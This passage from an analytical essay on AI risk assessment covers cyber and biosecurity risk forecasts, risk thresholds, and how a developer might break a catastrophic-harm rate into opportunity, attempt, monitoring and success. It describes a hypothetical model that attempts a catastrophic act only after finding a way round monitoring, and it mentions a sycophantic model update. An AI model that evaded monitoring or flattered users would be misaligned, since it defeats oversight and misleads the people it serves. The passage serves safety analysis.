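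Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended this approach to nine complete attack scenarios. They estimated the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with current AI than without it. For one scenario, nine experts gave estimates in two rounds, and they disagreed much more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities. The number of attackers separates B from C in the table, so one of the least certain inputs can determine the result. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now.

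The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a language model could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but tests soon showed that OpenAI's o3 could already do it.

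A later survey casts doubt on the 1.5% estimate. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 experts and forecasters about a similar outbreak when o3 was already available. Their median estimate was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's estimate without the new capability. The comparison is rough because the respondents were different and the definition also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that experts may expect a benchmark result to raise the risk more than they think it has once a model achieves it. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

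The respondents also predicted the results of the laboratory trial in which novices tried to build a harmless virus. Their median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete the core tasks, but 5.2% did. Virologists made the least accurate forecast, with a median of 40%. After learning the result, the respondents lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk only from 0.3% to 0.2%. This small change may be reasonable, because the estimate covered accidents as well as attacks, and an attacker might not be a novice. But it also means that even a good capability experiment may do little to establish the probability of a catastrophe.

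Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggest that companies should state how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds because they are easier to evaluate. If risk estimates improve, companies can give them more direct weight. Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

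Developers have mostly not taken the first step. OpenAI's framework describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that it scored 0% for stating its risk tolerance in numbers, because it gives no probability for any specific risk. Without a probability, nobody can work out what rate OpenAI would tolerate.

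### Catastrophic harm with no attacker

The argument for relying on the time and money an attacker would need works only for misuse. If a model could disable a power grid on its own initiative, the harm doesn't require an attacker with 40 hours and enough money to elicit it. The developer can still argue that the model lacks the ability. Otherwise, propensity matters however severe the harm is, even though nobody can directly measure a rate of one in 10¹¹.

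The developer can try to estimate the rate in parts. Suppose that one session in 10,000 gives the model an opportunity for a catastrophic act, and that the model attempts the act in one in 1,000 of those sessions. Monitoring misses one attempt in 100, and one in 100 of the missed attempts succeeds. Multiplying these gives one in 10¹¹, the tolerable rate for a billion uses a year. Each part would take at most about 30,000 clean trials to check.

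A cautious developer might instead assume that the model always makes the attempt, much as aircraft designers assume that a part will fail. The rate would then be one in 10⁸, or ten catastrophes a year. To get back to one a century, the developer would have to make its other protections a thousand times better or show that the model rarely tries. Evidence about propensity can therefore matter even when the harm is extreme.

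Multiplying the parts is safe only if each figure still holds in the cases that get past the earlier stages. Software engineers have faced a similar problem when they run several separately written versions of a program and hope the versions won't fail together. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can confirm that the versions fail independently when failure rates are very low. Independence would also fail for a language model that attempted the act only when it had found a way round the monitoring. Monitoring would then miss nearly every attempt, and the overall rate would be one in a billion, or one catastrophe a year.

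For this reason, a low propensity score is never enough to justify letting a highly capable model work unsupervised where it could cause a catastrophe. An afternoon of testing would be enough to rule out D, however, because its rate is high.

### When the model already has the capability

Once a developer knows that its model can do the dangerous task, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra and hacking, it can no longer argue that the model is safe because it lacks the ability. Another capability test may then add little, and the decision depends more on elicitation difficulty and propensity.

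The biosecurity panel's forecasts suggest that safeguards can matter a great deal at that stage. The median expert put the annual risk of a large epidemic at 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. With two sets of measures in place, the estimate fell to 0.4%, close to the original 0.3%. First, AI companies keep the weights of leading models private and protect those models against jailbreaks, which makes a plan harder to get. Second, the law requires companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Screening still helps after a jailbreak becomes public, because it makes a plan harder to carry out. These are forecasts, and nobody has tested the measures against real attackers.

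Whether the developer can undo its decision also matters. With a billion uses a year, D would cause about a million mild events if nobody intervened. If the developer withdrew the model after four days, as OpenAI roughly did with the sycophancy update, D would cause about 11,000. A developer can therefore accept a less certain estimate of propensity for a mild harm that it can detect quickly and stop. This doesn't apply to published weights or an epidemic, because withdrawing the model would come too late.

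The severity of an attack also doesn't show how much a model adds to the danger. If a few governments could already carry out the attack without AI, the added risk depends largely on how many other people the model enables to do it. Murray and colleagues found no consistent pattern across their nine cyber scenarios in whether AI helped weaker or stronger attackers more. For each threat, a developer would have to work out which attackers the model helps more, and whether the newly capable group could manage the effort needed to elicit the model's help.

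### Whether severe harms should dominate the decision

Most developers' frameworks require protections for a model that scores high on capability, rather than forbidding its release. Putting capability first therefore need not block every strong model, even though the knowledge that helps someone defend a network or study a virus can also help an attacker.

Kaur's rule also accounts for the harm caused by delaying a release. If a model would help defenders repair software before attackers could exploit it, holding it back does more harm, so L falls and the developer needs less evidence of safety. Someone who gave delay no weight would make L infinite, and no test result would justify a release.

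The objection has more force when the developer wants to publish the weights and so can't rely on safeguards. The developer can reply, as Meta did for Code World Model, that its model adds nothing to what is already available. This is a good argument for a single release, but many releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot. If each new open model raised the annual risk by 10% over the last, ten releases would multiply it by 2.6, even though none looked dangerous compared with the one before. Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would show the accumulated increase.

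The opposite objection is that many mild harms can outweigh a rare severe one, which is true of expected harm. A catastrophe that costs $100 billion once a century costs $1 billion a year on average. D's million mild events would cost as much if each did $1,000 of damage. On the first biosecurity panel's figures, the rise in risk from 0.3% to 1.5% means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. A chatbot with 500 million users would match that if it led to one death a year per roughly 400,000 users.

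There are reasons to give a catastrophe more weight than its average harm alone would justify. A society can usually recover from scattered losses and learn from them, while an epidemic may overwhelm its hospitals all at once. But these reasons don't justify ignoring mild harms, which take comparatively little effort to test for. When OpenAI released the sycophancy update, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Its tests for faults such as hallucination and deception served mainly to track progress. Scoring a few hundred more conversations for flattery would have added very little work.
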